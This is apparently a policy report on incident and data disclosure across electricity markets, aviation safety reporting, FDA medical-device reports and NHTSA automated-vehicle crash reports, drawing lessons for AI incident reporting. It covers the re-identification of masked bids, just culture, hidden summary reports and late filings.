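The Canadian province of Alberta published electricity offers without company names for almost 17 years, until May 2017. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, explain that a complete list came out only ten minutes after each hour. They found that companies could often identify a particular rival by the patterns in its offers. A company could in effect sign its offers, for example by always ending its prices in the same digits.

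According to Ravi, analysts at the province's market monitor estimated that publication had raised the average price by about 4%, or roughly $1.1 billion between 2010 and 2015. The regulator ordered the operator to stop publication. The operator had earlier called the price-fixing alleged by the monitor "miniscule" in the long run, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. Higher prices would not prove coordination, since a company that can predict its rivals' offers may be able to raise its own price without their help. *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, by Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, examines this unilateral effect.

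When Alberta later debated disclosure in its market for reserve power, many small producers wanted less of it and most larger ones wanted to keep it, according to the consultancy CRA (2023). This suggests that CAISO may have been wrong to expect publication to help small producers.

### Matching codes to power plants

Ravi, an independent researcher, tested whether masking works even after a long delay. Ravi took ERCOT's named records from January 2024 to September 2026, replaced the names with codes following PJM's published rules, and tried to recover the names from federal data. These data list each large generator's capacity and minimum output, each plant's monthly production, and the hours in which fossil-fuel units above 25 MW ran. Ravi did not use PJM's own records because they lack the true names needed to check the guesses.

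The method compares each code with every plant that has a generator, or set of generators, of roughly the right size. It uses six clues:

- whether the capacity and minimum output match;
- whether the unit offered more power in the months when the plant produced more;
- whether the days without offers fall on days when the plant stood idle;
- whether the plant's peak output matches the unit's stated maximum;
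- whether the offer prices fit the plant's fuel efficiency;
- whether a plant that opened or closed did so when the code appeared or disappeared.

A statistical model learned from the 2024 data how much weight to give each clue. It also searched for codes that probably belonged to the same plant, such as those with identical prices on the same days. Ravi then applied the model unchanged to data from the next two years.

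One gas unit of about 760 MW had 70 candidate plants, and the correct one ranked ninth on capacity alone. The unit made no offers on 150 days. A generator at the correct plant was idle on 126 of those days, although it was idle on only 39% of days overall. At the plant that best matched the unit's capacity, the closest generator was idle on only 48 of the 150. The monthly pattern also favoured the correct plant, and the model ranked it first.

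| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units scored | 366 | 322 |
| Best guess correct | 25% | 15% |
| Share of capacity in correct guesses | 32% | 20% |
| Right plant among the top five guesses | 45% | 39% |

In 2025 the best guess was right for 75% of gas-fired steam units but for only 6% of wind farms and 11% of solar farms. The federal data do not record the daily operation of wind and solar farms. Most of the drop in accuracy in 2026 came from gaps in that year's federal survey, which was not yet complete, but an attacker can wait for the full survey. Delay therefore makes a company's offers less useful to rivals but does not keep its name hidden.

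These rates cover only the units whose true plant was certain, a little over a quarter of those in the 2025 file. Most of the best guesses were wrong, though an attacker who names only the clearest matches does considerably better. Nobody has shown that the method works on PJM's data. It must be trained on a year of named records, and Ravi suggests that ERCOT's could be used but did not test this. PJM's fossil units look nearly as distinctive as those in Texas, since 95% of them ran on a pattern of days that no other unit in the region shared, compared with 97% in Texas.

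Naming plants in outage reports can also undermine the anonymity of bids. If a European operator published masked offers for each unit, an attacker could try to match them to the named outage messages, which give the exact times each plant was down. In New England, where codes are consistent, one correct match could expose a unit's offers in every file that uses its code.

### Totals can leak too

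An operator could publish totals instead of masked records. ERCOT releases market-wide totals two days after each operating day, but analysts would need totals for each fuel group to answer more detailed questions. Ravi tested whether daily fuel-group totals reveal the share of its power that a single unit offered at $250 per megawatt-hour or more. A rival that knows every other unit's offers can subtract them from the total to find the missing one. Colorado lets utilities publish a total of customer data if it covers at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15% of it. The two main groups of gas units met that standard every day in 2025, with more than 60 units each on a typical day, but subtraction still recovered the missing unit's share perfectly.

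An outsider who knows only when a unit was down can compare the total on those days with the total on the days just before and after. The difference is mostly that unit's share. Estimates made this way had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values in 2025 and 0.43 in 2026, where 1 would be a perfect match. For fossil units, the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.26. The risk that outsiders could estimate a unit's values therefore came mainly from a few renewable and hydro units with unusually high prices.

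Ravi proposes adding random noise to monthly totals through differential privacy, which limits how much any published result can depend on one unit's offers for the year. The parameter ε sets this limit. Apart from a very small chance of failure, removing the unit from the data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε requires more noise.

With ε at 10, Ravi caps each unit's contribution at 600 MW and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1,800 MW to each total for a fuel group and price band. The best-informed attacker's correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.23, while the market's supply curve is off by 11%. The formal guarantee is loose at this setting, since e^10 is about 22,000, so the case for using it rests mainly on the measured attack. The released monthly totals still have a correlation of 0.66 with the true ones for the large group of combined-cycle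 gas plants, but only 0.13 for combustion turbines, because noise large enough to hide one unit is too large for a small group's total to remain accurate.

You can't see what happened in a single hour from a monthly total, even an exact one. During a cold snap in January 2026, the price of electricity in Texas peaked at $1,817 per megawatt-hour, against an average of $75 for the month. Sellers offered 12.6 GW below $50 in that hour, while the monthly curve shows 34.7 GW below that price. To find out which companies held back power, an investigator would need the hourly records with company names, which the market monitor already has.

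## Aviation: protected reporters and de-identified data

Unlike an electricity market monitor, an aviation regulator often lacks the records it needs. Radar may show that two aircraft came too close, but often only a pilot or controller knows why, and that person may have made the mistake. Regulators therefore promise not to punish people who report honest mistakes, and remove names from the reports before sharing them. The European Union makes such reports compulsory, while the best-known American system is voluntary. A collision near Washington in January 2025 showed how little American authorities had done with their pooled data.

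### From a mechanic's mistake to a shared database

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires an airline mechanic who realises that she connected a flight-control cable wrongly to report it, even if the aircraft has since flown safely. The regulation covers any "occurrence" that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it. Reporting is mandatory when the occurrence may pose a significant risk and belongs to a listed category, such as maintenance problems or near collisions. The duty falls on individuals, including pilots in command, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and people who design, build or maintain aircraft. Employers must also run a voluntary reporting channel for anything else that staff think is dangerous.

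The report then moves through five steps:

1. The mechanic tells the airline within 72 hours of becoming aware of the mistake, unless exceptional circumstances prevent her.
2. The airline tells the national aviation authority within 72 hours of becoming aware itself. (Organisations certified by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, report to EASA instead.) If the mechanic and the airline both use all their time, the authority hears six days after she noticed.
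3. If the airline's analysis identifies an actual or potential risk, the airline sends any preliminary results and its planned action within 30 days of the mechanic's report.
4. It sends final results, where required, as soon as they are available and in principle within three months of her report.
5. The authority passes the report to the European Central Repository, a database for the whole EU, within 30 days of entering it in the national database. EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* counts the 30 days from receipt instead.

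The airline can therefore describe the event first and explain it later. If the airline has not supplied a required detail, an authority may enter "unknown", though it should do so rarely and fill the gap when it can. Unlike FERC's rules for gas traders, the regulation has no safe harbour for errors in a first report. It does require airlines and authorities to check that the stored report is consistent with what people first reported.

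At the airline, only the staff who handle reports may see the mechanic's name, unless an investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary. The national authority must never record her name in its database, though the record still includes the operator and the aircraft's registration. The airline could probably work out from its shift records who did the repair, so the mechanic needs protection from her employer even if her name is removed.

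Aviation regulators and accident investigators throughout the EU have full online access to the repository. Airlines, manufacturers and researchers can request information from it. If the information does not concern their own equipment or operations, they normally receive only totals, or de-identified reports that name neither people nor companies. Each country publishes a yearly safety review for the public with aggregated figures, and may also publish de-identified reports.

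### What "just culture" protects

The regulation's protections are based on "just culture", a principle under which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are still not tolerated.

The mechanic's airline may not treat her worse because of what she reported. No one may use the report against her, or against a colleague it mentions, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The state may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that it learned of only through the report. If an inspector had found the cable first, the state could have brought an administrative case, but it could not have used her report as evidence against her.

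A reporter loses these protections if she committed wilful misconduct. She also loses them if she showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and failed profoundly in her professional responsibility, and this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. Ordinary carelessness is well below that threshold, so a mechanic who misread a diagram would keep her protection. She would probably lose it if she knew the cable was wrong and signed off the aircraft to finish her shift.

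An honest mechanic can still be prosecuted, because national criminal law takes precedence over the ban on proceedings. Injured passengers can also sue under national law. Countries can choose to extend the protection to civil and criminal cases. The regulation requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will balance the needs of justice against the supply of safety information. It also lets authorities take any action that safety requires, such as grounding the aircraft.

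The regulation protects airlines less than individual employees. It defines a "reporter" as a natural person, and its rules on employers and disciplinary cases protect individuals. An airline could perhaps rely on the rule that states may not use information about occurrences to attribute blame or liability, and on the ban on proceedings over inadvertent breaches, which is not expressly limited to individuals. But the preamble justifies that ban by citing individuals' fear of incriminating themselves, and it calls for penalties against organisations that fail to analyse reports or correct the dangers they find.

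The frontier AI laws require companies to report incidents. Applying aviation's just culture to AI would protect an engineer who admitted disabling a control by mistake, but not necessarily her employer. Proposals to give AI companies similar protection need a separate justification, because a company decides how much to spend on preventing errors, while an engineer may lose her livelihood over one honest error.

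### Why American pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA, which has neither power, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System with the FAA's support since 1976. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can all use it. This arrangement protects reporters' confidentiality, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington collision by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

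NASA's specialists first read each report for hazards and alert the relevant organisations to anything critical. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and classify what happened. They add the resulting records to a publicly searchable database with reports going back to 1988. The public can therefore read individual accounts submitted to NASA, whereas an EU country may choose to release only totals.

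FAA regulations forbid the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the system excludes. Under FAA policy, if a pilot files within ten days of breaking a rule, or of becoming aware of the breach, the agency may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. This protection applies only if the breach was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no other violation on an FAA enforcement record in the previous five years. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, stamped with the date, so the pilot has proof of filing and NASA need not keep the name.

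The waiver applies even when the FAA learned of the breach from somebody else. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the mistake therefore has good reason to file promptly.

Regulators can also take part in reporting programmes directly. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, as Wei and Heim note. In the programme for airline staff, a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials decides whether to accept each report. At PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the Washington collision, an FAA representative sat on that committee. The committee can reject a report that is late or vague, or that appears to involve gross negligence, crime, drugs or deliberate falsehood. Once it accepts a report, nobody may use that report to discipline the employee.

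### How frank are the reports?

Nobody can count unreported mistakes directly, but reporting rates for other incidents offer a rough comparison. Airports and airlines reported an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the FAA, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. These collisions are rarely anyone's fault, so that figure is probably near the upper end of what voluntary reporting can achieve.

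Pilots filed 85 voluntary reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport from February 2020 to October 2024, about 18 a year. From 2021 to 2024, airliners' recorders logged 78 cases, about 20 a year, in which a nearby helicopter set off an automatic instruction to the crew, such as to climb or descend. The similar rates suggest that pilots reported a good share of their most alarming encounters, although the NTSB did not match the reports to the recorder data. Controllers, who have a legal duty to report such events by the end of their shift, filed only about eight reports a year.

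Controllers at the airport's tower told investigators they were comfortable using their own voluntary programme. But investigators also heard that events subject to mandatory reporting had gone unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". Some FAA staff would talk to them only because they had retired or were about to.

People also fail to report hazards for reasons other than fear. The NTSB found a generally non-punitive climate in the Army units that flew helicopters around Washington, but their brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision and gave no reasons for this. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that pilots elsewhere are deterred by the effort of filing, doubts that a report will change anything, and fear of the consequences. A promise not to punish people addresses only the fear. The EU regulation also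 requires employers to tell staff regularly what they have done about reported problems.

### The encounters near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet approaching Reagan National. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident partly to failures of airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

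After the crash, investigators obtained data from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), an FAA programme that pools data from airlines and other participants. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 a month. These encounters involved 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

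The 15,214 figure counts encounters recorded by radar, not warnings filed by pilots. The distinction is easy to miss because the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in March 2025 that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system (FlightGlobal). Not every encounter was a near collision. A controller may let a pilot who can see another aircraft take responsibility for keeping clear of it, and the radar data don't show when this happened. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close". *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

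The NTSB identified several other sources that had recorded the danger before the accident:

| Source | Close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 15,214, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Airliners' recorders | 78 instructions to crews and 5,328 milder alerts, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Voluntary reports from pilots | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
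| Mandatory reports from controllers | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Voluntary reports from controllers | 26, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA | 33, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

Some of these sources probably describe the same events, so their totals cannot be added together.

### Why nobody acted

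The FAA's air traffic organisation, which runs the control towers, had access to most of this information. One of its systems scans radar data for risky encounters and sends them to staff for review. It picked out 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, which includes a few months after the crash. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The NTSB found that reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. That was a poor test at an airport where the rules allowed aircraft to pass close together. Reviewers did not normally look up the voluntary reports, where they might have learned how an encounter had felt from the cockpit.

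Controllers at the tower had recognised the danger without any of this analysis. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground. Members of the group recalled hearing little about why managers had not moved the route. The NTSB also found no evidence that the FAA had done the annual reviews of the area's helicopter charts that its rules required.

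The FAA thus had a warning that named the place and proposed a remedy, but the people who could move the route did not have to respond to it. More data or better statistics might have strengthened the controllers' case, but would not have required them to respond.

One aggregate figure made the airport look safer than most, but it did not cover the last part of the approach, where the jet and the helicopter collided. Between February 2020 and February 2025, aircraft there received 13.9 automatic instructions to avoid a collision for every 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The equipment suppresses these instructions when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, to spare crews false alarms just before landing. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the airport. To detect risk closer in, it would have needed the milder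 alerts, which about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record.

PSA Airlines took part in ASIAS but saw new data only after three to six months and had no access to the radar measurements. The airline did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The Army did not take part and had no programme to monitor how its helicopters flew. In the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of the route that included the crash site exceeded the altitude limit there at least once.

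### How much did the missing names matter?

NASA's public reports were de-identified but still revealed the hazard, because they named the airport and described the helicopters. In one from April 2024, an airline pilot wrote that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below while the crew were preparing to land, with no warning from air traffic control. The pilot suggested better separation between helicopters and airplanes. However, the public record contained only 33 such reports from more than 35 years. The FAA also had a public database of near midair collisions but stopped adding to it in 2021 during a software change.

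Restrictions on access did more damage. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific airline accidents, and the programme's board must approve each request. Investigators therefore could not search the pooled data for patterns before an accident. Even after the collision, they received only summaries of the voluntary reports. The NTSB concluded that limited access to and use of the data had kept government and industry from identifying the danger.

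Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The FAA had no process for telling those involved, and the aircraft soon became hard to identify. Specialists who later studied 366 alarms near the airport could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123. A body that knows who was involved can warn an operator without revealing the identities to anyone else, but it has to do so while the records are recent.

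The FAA had the radar data, and its own controllers had told it where the danger was, so it cannot blame de-identification for its failure. Restricted access is a better explanation for the airlines and the investigators, but only a partial one. The Army could have joined ASIAS or asked the FAA for data, but did neither.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of encounters and their locations. It also asked the FAA to notify the operators involved while the data are still available. A database built from radar would not break any promise to pilots or controllers, because it would not depend on them reporting their own mistakes.

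## Medical devices: summary reports that hid individual failures

From 1997 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, let some manufacturers leave familiar kinds of injury and malfunction out of its public database and report them to the agency in periodic spreadsheets instead. A surgeon could therefore look up a device and find almost no failures when FDA had received reports of thousands. Many people outside the agency did not know that these reports existed.

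### What a manufacturer must report

FDA's current regulation, published in the eCFR as *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires manufacturers to report any event in which their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that harmed no one if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to such an outcome. This second requirement can apply, for example, when a hospital tells a manufacturer that an infusion pump stopped during a treatment but a nurse noticed before the patient was harmed. The regulation therefore covers near misses, which California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly leaves out.

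The company has 30 calendar days to file a report. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), that period starts when any employee learns of the event, so a company gains no time by keeping a complaint from its compliance staff. The company must investigate the failure and evaluate its cause. If it still lacks required information on day 30, it must file anyway, explaining what is missing and how it tried to obtain it. Once it has that information, it has another 30 calendar days to send a supplemental report, according to the eCFR.

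The manufacturer has only five working days to report if an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if FDA requests a five-day report in writing. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*, the manufacturer may discover the need for action from a trend as well as from a single event.

Thirty days is long by international standards. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026), a comparison of five authorities, lists limits of ten days for deaths in the EU and Canada, generally 15 days in Japan, and 24 hours in China. The EU allows two days for a serious threat to public health.

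FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which names the manufacturer and the device. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency must first remove trade secrets, private medical details, and the identities of the hospital and the person who reported the event.

A manufacturer that files a report does not necessarily admit that its device caused the harm. The statute, in OpenJurist's *21 USC 379v*, and FDA's regulation both let the company deny causation. Many companies also print a disclaimer on their report forms, as MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* describes. This protection is much narrower than a safe harbour. It helps a company answer the claim that filing was an admission, but it does not waive any penalty, and the facts in the report may still help a plaintiff.

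### Why FDA accepted summaries

FDA had about 15 people to review thousands of reports a month, according to Larry Kessler, a former official who proposed the summaries. In *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (KFF Health News, 2019), he said many reports were so alike that reading them individually was "mind-numbing". FDA had also taken on the search for trends itself. *Manufacturer Trend Analysis Deleted From Final MDR Rule* (The Gray Sheet) reports that FDA dropped a plan to make manufacturers compile trend analyses when it completed its reporting rule.

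Under alternative summary reporting, a manufacturer could ask FDA to exempt it from filing individual reports on well-known problems with a device. An exempted manufacturer instead sent a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could check for new problems or sudden increases. FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval For Adverse Events* (1997) covered breast implants, pacemaker electrodes and mechanical heart valves, among other devices. Manufacturers still had to file individual reports on events that required a five-day report and on deaths, except deaths involving mechanical heart valves.

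In the summary report files that FDA later released, each record gives the manufacturer, the model, the type of event and a code for what went wrong. But the format has no field for describing what happened, and FDA required the date of the event only for some breast implants.

Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, said in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* (2019) that the agency had granted 108 exemptions. Manufacturers filed 431,000 summary reports in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. The released files contain over six million records, some of which only supplement earlier ones. KFF Health News puts the number of injuries and malfunctions at 5.7 million.

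### What doctors could not find

The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler used to cut and seal tissue locked up. He searched MAUDE, FDA's public database of device reports, for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into FDA's internal database.

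KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, published these figures in March 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public* reports that FDA later counted more than 110,000 stapler malfunctions or injuries between 2011 and 2018, and that over 56,000 malfunctions were not public. The larger count presumably includes failures of the staples themselves, since MAUDE received so few reports about staplers.

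Covidien, a large stapler maker, used reporting exemptions until July 2017, according to its parent company, Medtronic. Its main rival, Ethicon, said it had not used them. A hospital comparing the two companies' public reports could have wrongly concluded that Covidien had the better safety record, because the exempted reports were missing. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports when promoting a product.

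Few people could correct the mistake. Kessler recalled that FDA had published the list of exempt devices when the programme began. By 2019, FDA declined to provide a complete list. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, had never heard of the programme. People who knew about it could request the records but might wait two years for an answer.

Breast implant makers had reported more than 350,000 injuries in summaries, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. KFF Health News also found separate exemptions for injuries alleged in lawsuits and deaths recorded in patient registries. Pelvic mesh makers could file a report that looked like a single injury in MAUDE but had a spreadsheet attached with as many as 1,175. Abbott, which makes a heart device, defended its registry exemption by saying that the registry had removed patients'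 identities, so the company could not easily tell which events it had already reported. Removing identities can therefore make incidents harder to count correctly.

### A steady total with a cluster inside it

Even someone who knows that a report is a summary may miss a failing product. Suppose a company sells three models of stapler and receives these reports of malfunctions:

| Model | First quarter | Second quarter |
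|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 84 |
| B | 60 | 62 |
| C | 20 | 57 |
| Total | 200 | 203 |

Failures of model C have nearly tripled, but the total rises by just 1.5% because failures of model A have fallen as hospitals replace it. A surgeon who sees only the totals has no reason to avoid model C.

An FDA reviewer could find the increase by sorting the spreadsheet by model, but might still miss its cause. If most of the failures involved a new cartridge, that could be described in individual reports, but a code for "failure to fire" would not show it. The spreadsheet would also arrive later. If the company learned of a failure on April 3, an individual report would be due by May 3, while a quarterly summary would not arrive until after June 30.

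The breakdown by model would not prove that model C is defective. If surgeons used three times as many model C staplers, the model's failure rate would have fallen slightly. FDA warns that its reports cannot be used to calculate rates, partly because it doesn't know how often people use each device. The manufacturer at least knows how many staplers it sold. If it concludes that the increase calls for urgent action, it must file a five-day report even if the device has an exemption. That safeguard works only if the manufacturer examines its own data and acts on what it finds.

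### Batching, totals and secrecy

FDA combined three choices that it could have made separately.

Letting manufacturers batch their reports saves FDA reviewers time, but the information arrives later and with less detail. It also rests on the doubtful assumption that a familiar problem needs less attention. Kessler said that staplers were an easy choice for the programme because they malfunctioned so often. FDA began reviewing their safety soon after the 2019 investigation and later reclassified them to increase oversight. Individual reports might not have prompted a review any sooner, since FDA already knew that staplers failed often.

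A regulator can collect full reports and publish only totals. FDA could have published quarterly counts while its own reviewers searched the full reports for clusters. In 2017 it began to require a "companion" report in MAUDE giving the number of events in each summary. Doctors could then see how many failures a manufacturer had summarised, though FDA still received the events in batches.

Neither choice required FDA to keep the summaries obscure. FDA says it did not publish the spreadsheets because their format was incompatible with MAUDE, but it could have published an up-to-date list of exempt devices without converting any records. The obscurity probably misled doctors more than the summaries did, because a doctor who knows reports are missing can discount a low count or ask for the rest. An authority that publishes AI incidents only as totals could avoid this problem by stating what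 the totals leave out, although it would still have to decide whether totals can protect a small group of developers.

### What replaced the programme

FDA ended alternative summary reporting in June 2019 and revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. Shuren presented the decision as a step towards transparency and said FDA had been winding the programme down since 2017. Over nine months in 2018, FDA still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the programme, according to RAPS's *FDA to end alternative summary reporting*.

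FDA released the records from 1999 to April 2019, but they are hard for a doctor to use. They come in compressed files that each cover one year (Lenz, 2019, *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*). Anyone totalling them must also avoid double-counting events that appear in a supplement or a companion report.

A newer programme, voluntary malfunction summary reporting, still lets manufacturers file quarterly summaries, but with tighter limits. The summaries appear in MAUDE and must not cover deaths or serious injuries. FDA can also require individual reports when it needs them to address a public health problem.

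These changes deal with the secrecy but keep much of the batching. More than 5,600 types of device qualify, including cardiac stents and mechanical heart valves, and manufacturers need not apply for an exemption or notify FDA before using the programme. Michael Carome of Public Citizen, which also opposed FERC's safe harbour regulation, told KFF Health News that the system favoured industry over public health. FDA argues that the programme lets reviewers spend more time on deaths and serious injuries. That is reasonable if manufacturers classify events correctly, but patient deaths often appear as injuries or malfunctions, according to the BMJ article described by MedTech Dive.

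### How late the reports are

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 initial reports that FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the researchers measured the time between the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event and the date FDA received the report.

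| Time taken | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) are known to have missed the deadline, including 1,004 reports of deaths and 198,051 of injuries. The proportion was 22.4% for high-risk devices and 6.9% for low-risk ones. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a total of over 1.2 million late reports, but that includes those without a usable date.

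Three companies filed 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (BD) with 25.2%, Medtronic with 19.5% and Dentsply with 10.1%. BD told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD's late reports partly reflect an effort to correct past failures, and a company that never checked its old records would look better in the study. But BD had those records all along, and FDA's regulation treats information in a manufacturer's possession as reasonably known to it.

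Another batch of late reports is harder to explain as a clean-up. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, and its late reports all arrived in the month its maker recalled it, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. The maker had sent other reports about the monitor on time throughout the study period.

The study does not establish why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed patients, and it relies on dates that the companies supplied. It could not test the five-day deadline because MAUDE does not mark which reports that deadline applies to, so an urgent report that arrived on day 29 would count as on time. The study also misses events that manufacturers never reported.

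Everhart and colleagues recommend that FDA enforce the deadline more actively and require manufacturers to state when they learned of each event. They also suggest that FDA or an independent body regularly publish a list of the manufacturers or devices with the most late reports. The list would give companies a reason to report promptly. It could also discourage them from searching their old records for missed events, unless it distinguished the reports found that way.

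## Automated vehicles: redacted reports and the cost of an incomplete one

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, publishes crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles under the companies' names, but a company can ask it to withhold the account of what happened. The reports are compulsory under a Standing General Order that the agency sent to 108 companies in June 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of its first two reports. It later paid a civil penalty and a criminal fine.

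### Which crashes, and how soon

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. A company may have to report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Handing control back to the driver at the last moment therefore does not by itself remove the duty to report.

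Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five calendar days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies have until the 15th of the following month to report less serious crashes of these systems.

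The five days start when the company has notice of the crash, and an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice. If it lacks some of the required information on day five, it must file what it has and explain the gaps. It must then file an update by the 15th of the month after any month in which it learns something materially new. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist on March 3 and its operator knows at once. The first report is due by March 8. If the operator learns on March 20 that the cyclist has died, it has until April 15 to update the report.

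A company that finds an error should tell NHTSA as soon as possible and mention the correction in an updated report. The order has no presumption of good faith like FERC's. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can lead to a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a series of related violations.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the rules were stricter when Cruise filed its reports, under an amendment that took effect in May 2023.

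| | From May 2023 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
| Updates | On day ten, then monthly if there is material news | Monthly if there is material news |
| Level 2 crash that only leads to a tow | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Reportable if it damages any property | Reportable if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |

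NHTSA wanted to streamline reporting, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, objected to the loss of the Level 2 towing reports and argued that the government should be strengthening the programme. The change to minor-crash reporting is narrower than it looks, since it mainly removes reports of scrapes in which someone else hits the robotaxi.

In 2026 NHTSA sought to extend and modify the data collection. Consumer Reports (2026) and the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), commented in May. In June, NHTSA still listed the 2025 amendment as the current version. That amendment requires reporting until April 2028.

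### The company's name is public, but its story may not be

A company may claim only three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA ruled out the other fields because police and public crash databases already release similar facts. By contrast, NASA removes names from pilots' reports and publishes the narratives.

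To withhold part of a narrative from the public, the company puts brackets around the words and sends NHTSA a letter justifying its claim of confidentiality. NHTSA asks for narrow claims and can reject them, but its online form automatically removes the bracketed words from the public version before anyone has ruled on the claim.

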